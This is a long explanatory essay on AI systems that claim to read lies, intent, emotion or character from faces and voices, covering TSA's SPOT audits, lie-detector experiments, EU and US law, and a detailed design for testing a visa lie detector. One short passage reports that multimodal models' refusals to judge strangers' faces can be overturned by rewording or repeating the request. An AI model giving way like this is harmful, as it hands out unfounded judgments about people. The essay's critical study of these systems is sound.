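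The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) reports 151,943 referrals for extra screening between May 2004 and August 2008, which led to 14,104 referrals to police and 1,083 arrests. The most common reasons for arrest were being in the country illegally (427 people), outstanding warrants (209) and fraudulent documents (166). TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these three groups. They also told GAO that nobody knew whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

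At least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports on at least 23 occasions. Some were on their way to training or fighting abroad and may have had no plans to harm the flight, so not all 23 occasions were clear failures. GAO suggested studying video of such people at checkpoints to see whether they had shown any of the signs. This would be a sensible way to get labelled examples, since later events had revealed something about the travellers' plans. Researchers would also need video of ordinary passengers in the same queues to learn how often harmless people show the same signs.

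Homeland Security instead tested SPOT against outcomes that were easier to observe. Its 2011 validation study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items, or if police arrested them. It compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 selected at random. SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome.

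GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) found serious flaws in the comparison. Suppose 10 points lead to a search and 15 to a call to the police (the real thresholds were secret). A passenger selected by SPOT already has 10 points and needs only five more for the police to be called, while a passenger selected at random may start with none and need all 15. Since nobody can be arrested at the checkpoint unless the police are called, there would be more arrests among SPOT's passengers even if both groups contained the same number of wanted people.

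This flaw affects the arrest figures more than the figures for false documents, which officers could find without calling the police. The officers also knew which passengers came from the random sample, so they may have searched them less carefully. Some officers improvised their random selection, for example by calling out "seven" and picking the seventh passenger. The TSA collected 61% of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT sample, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller. Homeland Security disputed GAO's criticisms and maintained that the study's results were reliable.

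Another study, of a similar programme in a different country, found that passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour were more likely to need further questioning than passengers selected at random. But the two groups also differed in their physical attributes, and this gap in questioning disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who matched them on those attributes. They concluded that the first result was "more the result of profiling" than of behaviour detection. The study was small, but it used the kind of matching that the SPOT study lacked.

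Even a flawless comparison would have measured something other than success in finding terrorists. Someone with a false passport has a reason to look nervous at a checkpoint, but a terrorist with valid papers may not look nervous. In a 2008 study for the Defense Department, the JASON group of scientific advisers criticised behaviour detection programmes for counting the discovery of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists. It found no scientific evidence that observers could infer intent from signs of fear or nervousness.

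The choice of signs may have made this worse. According to The Intercept (2015), people involved in SPOT said its checklist drew partly on programmes for catching drug smugglers and unauthorised immigrants. Nearly 90% of the arrests in a leaked TSA document were for being in the country illegally. A malintent classifier trained on the TSA's arrest records would have learned to pick out people with immigration problems.

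Officers also disagreed about what they were seeing. In 2011 and 2012, individual officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and the airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. Some variation is reasonable because airports have different passengers. But 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that some of the signs were open to interpretation, and the TSA had not tested whether two officers watching the same passenger would give the same points.

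The TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 provided valid evidence for any of the signs they were cited for, which left 28 of the 36 signs with no valid evidence.

According to GAO, the TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved its officers to ordinary screening. The agency kept using the method, and HSToday reports that by January 2019 the TSA had trained 2,541 screeners at 117 airports to use the revised list.

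The TSA also argued that SPOT deters terrorists and that deterrence is hard to measure, and GAO agreed that it is hard to measure. In Oklahoma, the researchers could measure deterrence because many arrestees had used drugs and urine tests exposed the lies that the software missed. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that an airport with no behaviour officers would almost certainly have none in a given year either. The absence of attacks is therefore no evidence that the officers deterred anyone. A visible patrol with no checklist might also deter people just as well.

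### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Pentagon's plans for its polygraph show that it can be hard to find out what a government is testing. According to Sternstein, the Pentagon was still preparing the AI tools for estimating trustworthiness described in its declassified slides as of July 2026. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised the idea, and Defense News asked the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to respond.

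At the end of September the agency said that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include micro-expression or vocal analysis. It said the research also did not include generative AI, large language models or the coding of facial movements, but that the agency would continue to monitor these technologies in case they became useful.

The agency's statement did not address the models for finding "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. A model can sort transcripts into "deceptive" and "truthful" without generating text or analysing the sound of a voice, so the statement could be accurate even if work on these models continues. The statement also contains no test results, so it gives no reason to think the remaining methods work.

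Testing them would be difficult because the agency rarely learns which of the people it clears are hiding something serious. Examiners' verdicts on old interviews would make poor labels. Confessions would be better, but they would leave out everyone who lied and was never caught.

### What people do with a verdict

Designers of these systems often leave the final decision to a person, hoping the person will catch the software's mistakes. Whether the person catches them depends partly on who asked for the software's verdict. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected one true and one false statement about weekend plans from each of 768 people. They paid the writers a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. A classifier trained on these statements was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the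 lies but labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

The researchers then asked 2,040 other people to judge one statement each, with a small bonus for a correct answer. Everyone knew that half the statements were lies. Without the classifier, people accused the writer of lying only 19% of the time, and their judgements were no better than chance.

Some participants could buy the classifier's verdict for five pence, and about 31% of them asked for it. Most of those who received it followed it. When the verdict was "lie", they were more willing to make an accusation than people who had received the same verdict without asking. They were not simply more suspicious by nature, because people who asked for the verdict but did not receive it did not make significantly more accusations than others.

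More accusations were not necessarily bad in this experiment, because half the statements were lies and people accused too few writers. But if one statement in ten were a lie, only 16% of the classifier's accusations would be correct.

A later experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study by Loconte and others in which 373 people each read ten statements about real-life experiences, along with an AI's verdict and confidence level. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the more people moved their judgement towards "true". They also became more suspicious when the AI was confident that a statement was true.

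This resistance reduced accuracy when the AI was good. One group worked with a system that was 90% accurate on these statements, but only 76% of the group's final judgements were right. Another group worked with a system that was 54% accurate and got 57% right, so human review improved only slightly on the poor detector.

The two results are compatible, because everyone in Loconte's study received a verdict without asking for one, and people in von Schenk's experiment who had not asked for a verdict were also less willing to follow an accusation. Loconte's participants had no money at stake, and nobody in either experiment had to question a suspect or justify a decision to a supervisor. But a detective who runs a suspect's statement through a lie detector has chosen to get a verdict, and so is more like the people who paid five pence for one than those who received one unasked. If so, the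 people most likely to use such software are also the least likely to question its accusations.

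## Should such studies be published and such systems be allowed?

When Kosinski and Wang announced their study of sexual orientation in 2017, the US campaign groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called it flawed and dangerous. These are separate objections. The first is that such a system doesn't work, because its scores don't measure the trait, and the second is that it would be harmful if it did work.

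Tests on matched groups and new people can show whether a system works, but not whether an accurate system would be harmful. That depends on who would use it and what they would do to the people it flags. Andrews and colleagues report, for example, that 63 countries outlawed homosexuality in 2024 and that 11 of them punished it with death.

A critic can consistently say that the software doesn't work and that nobody should use it even if it did. But pressing one objection can weaken the other. A campaigner who warns that software will expose gay people concedes that it works and advertises it to anyone who wants to expose them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues complained that much of the ethical criticism of the 2017 study implicitly assumed that its science was valid. But if campaigners argue only that the software doesn't work, they have no objection left if a later version does.

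A useless system can also do harm if people believe in it. If police arrest men because of a classifier that is no better than chance, they will still ruin those men's lives. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues warned that believing faces reveal criminality would do great harm to society.

### Publishing as a warning

Kosinski and Wang defended publication as a warning about privacy. In a statement published by Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2017), they wrote, "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it." They argued that companies and governments already used face recognition and knew it could reveal sensitive traits, but that the public did not know this. They believed they had given no advantage to people who wanted to invade others' privacy, because they had used only standard methods and tools that anyone could get. According to KQED, they told GLAAD and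 the Human Rights Campaign that dismissing the results without assessing the science did gay people "a great disservice".

Kosinski and Wang also cite as a precedent Kosinski's 2013 paper showing that people's Facebook "Likes" could reveal intimate traits. They say Facebook stopped making Likes public by default within weeks of its publication. They accept that a warning about faces is harder to act on, since few people would cover theirs. They also expect hackers and foreign intelligence services to ignore privacy laws, and conclude that gay people's safety depends more on tolerance and human rights than on secrecy.

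Their claim that companies were ahead of them has some support, since Faception was already advertising its classifiers in 2016. Their claim that they gave intruders no advantage is weaker. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) uses their study as an example of research that is easy to misuse. Even without code, a paper can give people the idea of using data in a harmful way, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an "idea hazard".

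Hagendorff argues that publication is a matter of degree. Researchers can describe only the idea, or they can also release a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code or a finished product. Hagendorff wants them to decide how much to release by considering how many people could be hurt, how soon, and how much skill misuse would take. This would help with a new and powerful model, but it would have made little difference in 2017, because the face-recognition network was already public and anyone with enough labelled photographs could have repeated the work from a short description.

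The case for secrecy is strongest when a study's result is true, because a false result doesn't give anyone a real ability to expose people's hidden traits. Reviewers should ask for better evidence if they think a paper is wrong, and for less detail if they think it is right and dangerous.

### The letter against predicting crime from faces

The Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter about Harrisburg University's paper in June 2020. More than twenty scholars contributed to early drafts, according to *Who We Are* on the coalition's website. The coalition urged the publisher, Springer, to withdraw the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. It also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies, according to an article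 reposted on Vulners.

The letter argues mainly that the category of "criminality" is itself racially biased, as quoted in *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*. A classifier trained on arrest records would copy that bias, however accurate it was. The letter added that publication by a major publisher would help legitimise such systems. This is a good reason to reject a paper that presents arrests or convictions as criminality.

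The case for refusing every study of the subject is weaker. A strict rule could also have blocked Bowyer and colleagues' critical experiment with mugshots. Publication lets critics look for mistakes, which they can't do with the unpublished Harrisburg paper. Kosinski and colleagues published the average faces from their study of political views, along with a map of the regions that mattered most. From these, Andrews and colleagues worked out that liberal students may simply have tilted their heads further forward, which would make their chins look smaller. They suggested that a future study hold participants' heads still with a bite bar.

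More narrowly, Spanton and Guest demand that reviewers, publishers and funders question strong claims based on weak statistical evidence. Andrews and colleagues explain why this often doesn't happen in machine learning. Researchers post papers online and build on one another's work before anyone has reviewed it. Conferences reward novelty and clear numerical results, and their overworked reviewers often know little about the subject being predicted, such as personality or crime.

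### Banning the whole category

Andrews and colleagues think the scientific and ethical failures are connected, because anyone who acts on a model's output is also acting on a theory about what caused it. They imagine a medical program that attributes a woman's nausea, sweating and jaw pain to anxiety when she is having a heart attack. If the program was trained on the records of doctors who made the same mistake, its diagnosis could match those records perfectly and she could still go home untreated.

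*Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) argues that judging people's character, abilities or prospects from their bodies or behaviour is unjust in itself, and that lawmakers should ban software that does it. Unlike objections about the harm bad inferences cause, this one applies even to a system whose inferences are right.

They also reject safeguards such as consent or human review, which they say shift the debate from whether to use such software to how to use it. They imagine officials measuring people's skulls with calipers throughout public life, and argue that having a supervisor check the measurements would not make this acceptable. They are equally opposed to judging each product on its evidence, because regulators would have to fight every developer in turn in a "battle of physiognomic substantiation". There are precedents for a general ban. Georgia, for example,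 lets counties prohibit phrenology and fortune-telling for payment.

Stark and Hutson weaken their case by also saying that these technologies predict no better than "random number generators". Several systems do better than chance, including the one that predicted political views from standardised photographs. The argument from injustice doesn't depend on this claim, which a developer could use to change the subject from justice to accuracy.

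The breadth of Stark and Hutson's definition is a bigger problem. It covers inferring body composition, and inferring people's capabilities from their behavior, so it could include medical software and ordinary tests of skill. They also dismiss using such systems to help disabled people, but a blind person who wants to know whether a friend is smiling may reasonably disagree.

### Restricting uses and leaving the questions open

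A third position is to allow the research but restrict how people may use it. The main advantage is that a ban on a use can take effect before scientists agree, while researchers can still expose false claims.

Goldenfein accepts that some bans and efforts to remove bias are worthwhile, but thinks the law should also challenge the idea that computation reveals who people really are. A court could then treat a score as a claim the person may dispute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is your face gay?* (2022) objects to the research itself, arguing that AI researchers are asking the wrong questions.

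Research and use are not fully separate, which weakens this position. A published accuracy figure can help a company sell software in a country that does not restrict it. But a ban on publication would not stop companies from doing the research privately, and outsiders would then have no way to check it.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act broadly follows the third position. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but since February 2025 it has banned several uses:

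- Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Sorting individuals by their biometric data, such as face or voice measurements, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work.
- Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

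These bans apply however accurate the system is. For the first ban, the Act's preamble cites both doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power between employers and employees, which would remain if the science improved.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 clarify what the ban on inferring emotions at work covers. The ban protects job applicants as well as employees. It stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'. Software that infers emotions only from the content of a written message is outside the ban, because the text isn't biometric data. The medical exception doesn't cover monitoring employees' general stress levels.

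The Act's list of forbidden biometric inferences leaves out personality, honesty and criminality, so a company may sell software that estimates extraversion from selfies. If an employer uses that software to assess applicants, it counts as "high-risk", a category that the Act regulates but doesn't ban. Most emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is also high-risk, as are lie detectors for police and border authorities, so a government could still use a system like iBorderCtrl.

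Developers of high-risk systems will have to document their data, including their assumptions about what the data measure, and state how accurate the system is. This comes close to requiring them to show construct validity. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. It also lets developers of police and border lie detectors assess their own compliance. A developer could report high accuracy on courtroom clips without showing that the software had learned anything about lying.

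These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments kept the existing bans, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, and added two more that start on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect trait inference. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

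### Lie detectors and hiring in US law

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, but it has restricted lie detectors at work since 1988. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using them on applicants or employees. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to judge a person's honesty. It would probably also cover a video system that scored applicants' truthfulness.

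The law exempts federal, state and local government employers, so it doesn't stop the Pentagon from using a new polygraph on its own staff. Some private employers, such as security firms and drug manufacturers, may test certain people, but only with a polygraph, so a security firm couldn't switch to a face-reading lie detector even if it were more accurate. Federal regulations exclude written and oral "honesty tests" from the law, even when a machine scores them, so the law may allow software that analyses only an applicant's words.

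Massachusetts has a broader law, which forbids employers to use any device or written examination as a purported lie detector, whether or not it works. In 2023 a job applicant named Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law, alleging that it had required a recorded video interview, with a question about integrity, and that software had analysed his face and voice. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2024, but the two sides later settled, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

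Other US rules do require evidence. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose hiring test disadvantages people of one race or sex must show that the test is related to the job. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make misleading claims about accuracy. Stark and Hutson would rather have lawmakers declare all physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive, so that the Commission wouldn't have to disprove each claim.

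| Rule | What it covers | Does evidence of validity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | Emotion recognition at work and in education, some biometric sorting, crime prediction from profiling alone | No |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Police and border lie detectors, other emotion recognition, hiring software | Yes, but with no minimum accuracy |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Lie detectors at most private employers | No |
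| Massachusetts lie-detector law | Tests of honesty by employers | No |
| Title VII | Hiring tests that disadvantage a protected group | Yes, the test must be related to the job |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Misleading claims by sellers | Yes, if the seller makes a claim about accuracy |

### Companies that withdrew

Some companies have stopped offering these inferences even though no law required them to. HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments. It said its language analysis had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added significant value, meaning that the face scores lacked incremental validity.

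Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the tools in its face-analysis service that inferred emotional states, gender, age and several other attributes. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft said experts disagreed about what emotions are and whether such inferences hold across regions and groups, and it also mentioned privacy and the risk of discrimination. It kept some of the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

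Companies that sell general-purpose models now restrict such uses in their terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) quotes OpenAI's rules against predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling, and against inferring emotions at work or in education without a medical or safety reason. The wording is close to the AI Act's, but OpenAI's rules have no general exemption for research. The paper warns that they could stop researchers from using the models to study online signs of violence.

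Terms of service also have little effect if the model answers anyway. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of how image-and-text models treat sensitive traits, cites earlier findings that refusals depend on how a user words a request and can change when the user repeats it. A user who is refused a judgment about a stranger's face may therefore get one by asking again.

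## What would a convincing test look like?

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell lie detectors to border authorities will assess their own compliance. A buyer who wants better evidence needs a test the system could fail. Suppose a company says its video system detects lies in visa interviews. The study below and its numbers are invented, but researchers could run it with existing methods.

### The claim, the people and the setting

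The claim that a system "detects lies" is too vague to be proved wrong, so the company and the researchers first agree on a more exact one. It covers adults applying for tourist visas at one consulate, who answer three set questions about their job, their past travel and who is paying for the trip. The company claims that, using only face and voice, the system will flag at least 60% of the applicants who knowingly give a false answer and at most 5% of the others.

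If 2% of applicants lie, about one in five flags would be correct. That might justify a phone call to an employer, but not a refusal. The claim also doesn't cover whether the applicant will go home afterwards, which is what many visa officers most want to know. That is an intention, and testing for it would need a different study.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, distinguishes the population a claim is about from the list researchers sample from. Here the population is everyone who applies at the consulate, and the list is its appointment book. The researchers pick 2,000 appointments at random over a whole year, so the sample includes summer students and nervous first-time travellers. Everyone sits in the same room in front of the same camera. The officers don't see the system's verdicts during the test, so nobody is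 refused a visa because of them.

### Finding out who lied

Investigators who have not seen the verdicts check the 2,000 applicants' answers against employers' records, passport stamps and bank statements. When an answer is false, they ask the applicant to explain it, because some people mix up dates. This audit uses real lies with real consequences. But it will find only about 40 liars, and it will count anyone with good enough forgeries as honest.

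The researchers therefore also recruit 600 volunteers who already hold visas, and randomly assign half of them to lie about one answer. The volunteers go through the same interview, and each earns a bonus if the officer believes them. The test needs the honest volunteers because, if all the honest people were real applicants, the system could score well just by distinguishing volunteers from applicants.

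The airport trial in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) shows that such a design is practical. The researchers sent participants with invented cover stories through security at major European airports, where agents did not know which passengers were participants. Letting participants invent their own lies makes the lies more natural, but researchers still have to check that people followed their instructions. Loconte and colleagues estimate that studies of written or transcribed lies report accuracy 5.7 points higher when researchers rely on instructions alone than when they can verify each statement.

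Researchers can also tempt people into a real transgression instead of telling them to lie, as *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* describes. This raises the stakes, but people who give in to temptation may differ from those who resist, a problem that random assignment avoids. Researchers should not use observers' judgments of who was lying as labels. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, argue that models trained on such labels fall short of what forensic scientists already require for comparing fingermarks and voices.

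The 40 real liars are a check on whether the volunteers' lies resemble real ones. If the system flags 60% of the lying volunteers but only 25% of the real liars (10 of 40), the volunteers' lies were a poor substitute.

### What the rival explanations predict

A system that responds to nervousness could pass a test that only compares liars with relaxed, honest people. The researchers therefore divide the 300 honest volunteers into three groups of 100. The first group gets no special instructions. The second hears beforehand that the officer has doubts about their file. The third memorises true answers and recites them.

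| If the system responds to | Liars | Honest, no instructions | Honest, under suspicion | Honest, reciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Many flags | Few | Few | Few |
| Nervousness | Many flags | Few | Many | Few |
| Rehearsed speech | Many flags | Few | Few | Many |

Random assignment gives the liars and the honest volunteers about the same mix of sex, age and nationality, so these traits can't explain a high score among the volunteers. These traits could still cause false alarms among real applicants, so the researchers also report the audit results for each group.

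### Fixing the analysis and locking away the answers

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this in two steps. Before training a model, researchers record what they will predict, on which data, how they will measure success and which baselines they will use. Before testing it, they record the final model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already accessed the test data.

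They show why this matters with an example about how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was nearly 100% accurate, because few posts are shared that often. When the model predicted the number of shares instead, it explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

Hofman and colleagues also tried their procedure with six doctoral students and asked what they would do if a test score was disappointing. Half described reusing the test data, such as by changing the model's settings and testing again. A score from reused test data no longer shows how well the model will do on new cases.

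The plan for the visa study specifies the software version, the threshold and the results that would count as failure. Under the plan, every inconclusive verdict also counts as an error.

In a convincing test, an independent laboratory would keep the recordings and the answers. The company would deliver a finished copy of its system, and the laboratory would run it once and publish the result, whatever it was. Allowing only one run prevents the company from submitting many versions and advertising the best score. If 100 useless systems each guessed on 121 clips, their average score would be 50%, but the best would typically score about 61%.

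The 2026 lie-detection contest took some of these precautions. Zhu and colleagues required teams to submit their models and code so the organisers could reproduce the results, and they fixed the threshold in advance. But one stage used test clips from DOLOS, a published collection, so other researchers already had the answers.

### How many people are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests of language models, and they apply equally to lie detectors. For an accuracy measured on independent cases,

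95% margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of cases).

The courtroom collection has 121 clips of 56 people. If every clip counts as independent, the margin of error at 75% accuracy is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 121), or about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 83%. But a system that judges people by something that stays the same from clip to clip, such as face shape, will tend to be right or wrong about all of a person's clips that share a label. If only the 56 people count as independent, the margin is about 11 points.

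Miller's method for related cases gives a margin that depends on how closely each person's results agree. The margin can exceed 11 points here because one person appears in at least 21 of the clips. If the results for each person's clips were either all correct or all incorrect, the margin would be about 18 points.

Small differences between systems on this collection therefore mean very little. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.82% accuracy on the courtroom clips, compared with 86.70% for the next best system, a difference of one or two clips out of 121.

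Each person in the visa study gives one interview, so the number of interviews equals the number of people. With 300 lying volunteers, the margin of error around 60% is about 5.5 points. The system would have to flag at least 197 of them (65.7%) to show that its true detection rate is at least 60%. The audit should provide about 1,960 honest applicants, and the system could flag no more than 80 of them for its false-positive rate, including the margin of error, to stay below 5%. The study needs volunteers because finding 300 real liars would mean auditing about 15,000 applicants.

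### Better than what?

The system should beat simpler methods on the same recordings. Among the volunteers, a program that uses only age, sex and nationality should score about 50%, so it is easy to beat. A program that uses only how long people take to answer is harder to beat. If it does as well as the video system, the consulate could just time people's answers instead.

The officers who conducted the interviews also record their own verdicts. Miller recommends comparing two systems case by case, because some cases will be easier than others for both. Suppose the video system judges 75% of the volunteers correctly, the officers judge 65% correctly, and exactly one of the two is right in 30% of cases. About 230 interviews would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 930.

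Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. In Ormerod and Dando's trial, agents who looked for suspicious signs caught 3% of the deceptive participants in January 2012 and none in June. Agents trained to ask unexpected questions and test the answers caught 63% and 74% in the same months. A video system could easily beat the first group and still do worse than the second. Ormerod and Dando market the questioning method, so it also needs an independent test.

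### A second consulate, and afterwards

If the system passes, the researchers repeat the study at a consulate in another country, with different officers, languages and cameras, and the company may not adjust the threshold. *DecepGPT* shows how much accuracy can depend on the data. The model scored 87.82% on the courtroom clips, but averaged only 60.11% when its developers trained it on two collections and tested it on a third. The courtroom clips were not among those three collections, so the drop also reflects different kinds of lies.

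Testing at one extra consulate still gives a small sample of consulates. If accuracy varies a lot from place to place, interviewing another thousand people in the same building will not show how much it varies.

At the second consulate, officers could then see the system's verdicts in a randomly chosen half of the interviews. The researchers would compare how many proven false answers the officers found per hundred hours of checking, with and without the verdicts. This would test the officers and the system together, which is how the consulate would use them.

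Testing has to continue after the system goes into use, because applicants may learn what triggers a flag and the company will update its software. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes a British model that predicted which patients in hospital with covid would get worse. It had performed well on more than 8,000 patients, but it needed a new test once vaccines and other treatments had arrived.

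The consulate should keep auditing a random sample of applicants, including people the system did not flag, to find out how many liars it misses. The consulate should also decide in advance what false-alarm rate would make it switch the system off. Each major update needs a new locked test, with recordings the company has not seen.

### Twins and group photographs

Bowyer and colleagues think nobody can read criminality from faces, but they suggest three more convincing designs for researchers who disagree.

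One test would have a classifier compare photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. Twins share their genes and age, and usually their childhood home. If the classifier picked the right twin more often than chance, the cause would have to be something they don't share, such as weight, scars, grooming or the source of the photograph. If it did no better than chance, the result would count against the idea that a criminal life marks the face. Neither result would test the theory of the born criminal, because both twins would inherit the same criminal face. The study would also need about 385 such pairs for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and they would be hard to find.

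Another design uses two people cropped from one group photograph, such as a sports team picture. One has a criminal record, and the other is the person in the picture who looks most like him. Both faces come from the same camera at the same moment, so the classifier cannot rely on differences between photo sources. Success would show that ordinary photographs contain some information about criminal records, but not whether that information lay in bone structure, expression or grooming, or whether police arrest people who look a certain way. Failure would also be ambiguous, because choosing lookalikes removes some facial differences the classifier might have used.

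The last proposal is sequestered evaluation, in which outsiders hold the test data and limit the number of submissions. This prevents developers from adjusting a model until it does well on one particular test. But it does not remove confounds, so Hashemi and Hall's network could still have scored 97% on a sequestered test if the test photographs had come from the same sources as the training data.

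Researchers who study lies can film the same person lying and telling the truth, which is a better control than a twin, but nobody can do this with a criminal record.

### Checklists and opponents

Reporting standards help readers check whether researchers took these steps. The 32 items in REFORMS include how the researchers measured the outcome, how they kept anyone from appearing in both the training and test data, and where they expect the findings not to hold. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for medical tests that also suits a lie detector well. Researchers who follow it report the system's intended use, whether the people who established the truth knew the system's verdicts, and how they handled inconclusive results.

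A checklist can't make a weak study strong, and researchers can leave parts of it empty. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for sample size, bias assessment, registration and access to data are blank. Researchers also often fail to share data they have promised. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. For 1,669 of those papers, they did not share it.

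Critics can do more if they help to design the study. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree decide together what evidence would settle their disagreement, collect it and publish the result jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* describes one such collaboration between the researchers behind a disputed study, two critics and an impartial referee. Both sides registered their competing predictions in advance, and the original researchers also specified what figure would count as a problem.

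For the visa study, the company's engineers and their critics would first agree on the claim, the three honest groups and the pass mark. The engineers could not then call the volunteers unrealistic, and the critics could not add a requirement. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary research but thought the results were of higher quality, and few gave up their original theory. Nobody from an abandoned project replied, so the survey probably makes the method look easier than it is. A company also has more to lose than a professor, and may agree to such a test only if a buyer insists.

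### Testing emotion and personality instead

Suppose the company claims instead that its system can tell how frustrated people are while they try out a website. The researchers ask people to rate their frustration from 0 to 100 every few minutes, so the claim should be about reported frustration. They also randomly give half the participants a website that keeps freezing. The system then has to predict the ratings more accurately than a program that uses only whether the website froze.

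A convincing test needs many people. Riley and colleagues describe a model that used brain scans and bodily signals to predict how much pain people reported. In a test on 53 people, it explained 40% of the variation, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points would take 886 people. Recording the same 53 people more often would not substitute for testing more people.

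A personality score is harder still to test, because researchers can't assign people to be extraverted. They can photograph everyone under the same conditions and compare the scores with a retest, questionnaires, friends' ratings and predictions based on age and sex alone. But some unmeasured difference between people could always explain the result, so even an excellent study of personality would be less conclusive than the experiment on lying. Estimating a correlation of 0.24, the average in Kachur and colleagues' study, to within 0.05 would take nearly 1,400 people. An employer who wants to know whether the score predicts job performance must also hire people without using the score, because rejected applicants have no performance to measure.

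### Reading a claim

Most readers will see only a paper's abstract or a company's website. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026), for example, claims in its full title that AI does this "much more correctly than human interviewers". Before accepting this claim, a reader should find out how the researchers knew which applicants had lied and whether the interviewers could ask follow-up questions. The table lists these and other questions to ask about such claims.

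| Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | Usual evasion |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system detect, and in whom? | A definition, a population and a use, exact enough to be proved wrong | A broad word such as "intent" or "trustworthiness" |
| How did the researchers know the right answers? | Records or random assignment, checked by people who had not seen the scores | "Expert-labelled data" |
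| What else differed between the groups? | Both groups from one source, and the score of a model given only the other differences | A heat map centred on the face |
| How many people were in the test? | The number of people, none of them in the training data, and a margin of error | The number of clips or images |
| Who held the answers, and how many attempts were there? | One run of a finished system by an outside laboratory | The best of many results |
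| What did the system beat? | Simple baselines and the best existing procedure, on the same cases | A comparison with untrained people watching short clips |
| How many of the people flagged would be innocent? | Both error rates, and the base rate where the system will be used | Accuracy on a test where half the people have the trait |
| What happened to the unclear cases? | A count of everyone who entered the study | Accuracy among "conclusive" results |
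| Does it work elsewhere? | The unchanged system, tested at a new site | A new version trained on data from that site |
| Who checks it after release? | Random audits that include people it cleared | Satisfied customers |
| Can outsiders verify any of this? | Published data and code, or access for an independent tester | "Available on request", or a trade secret |
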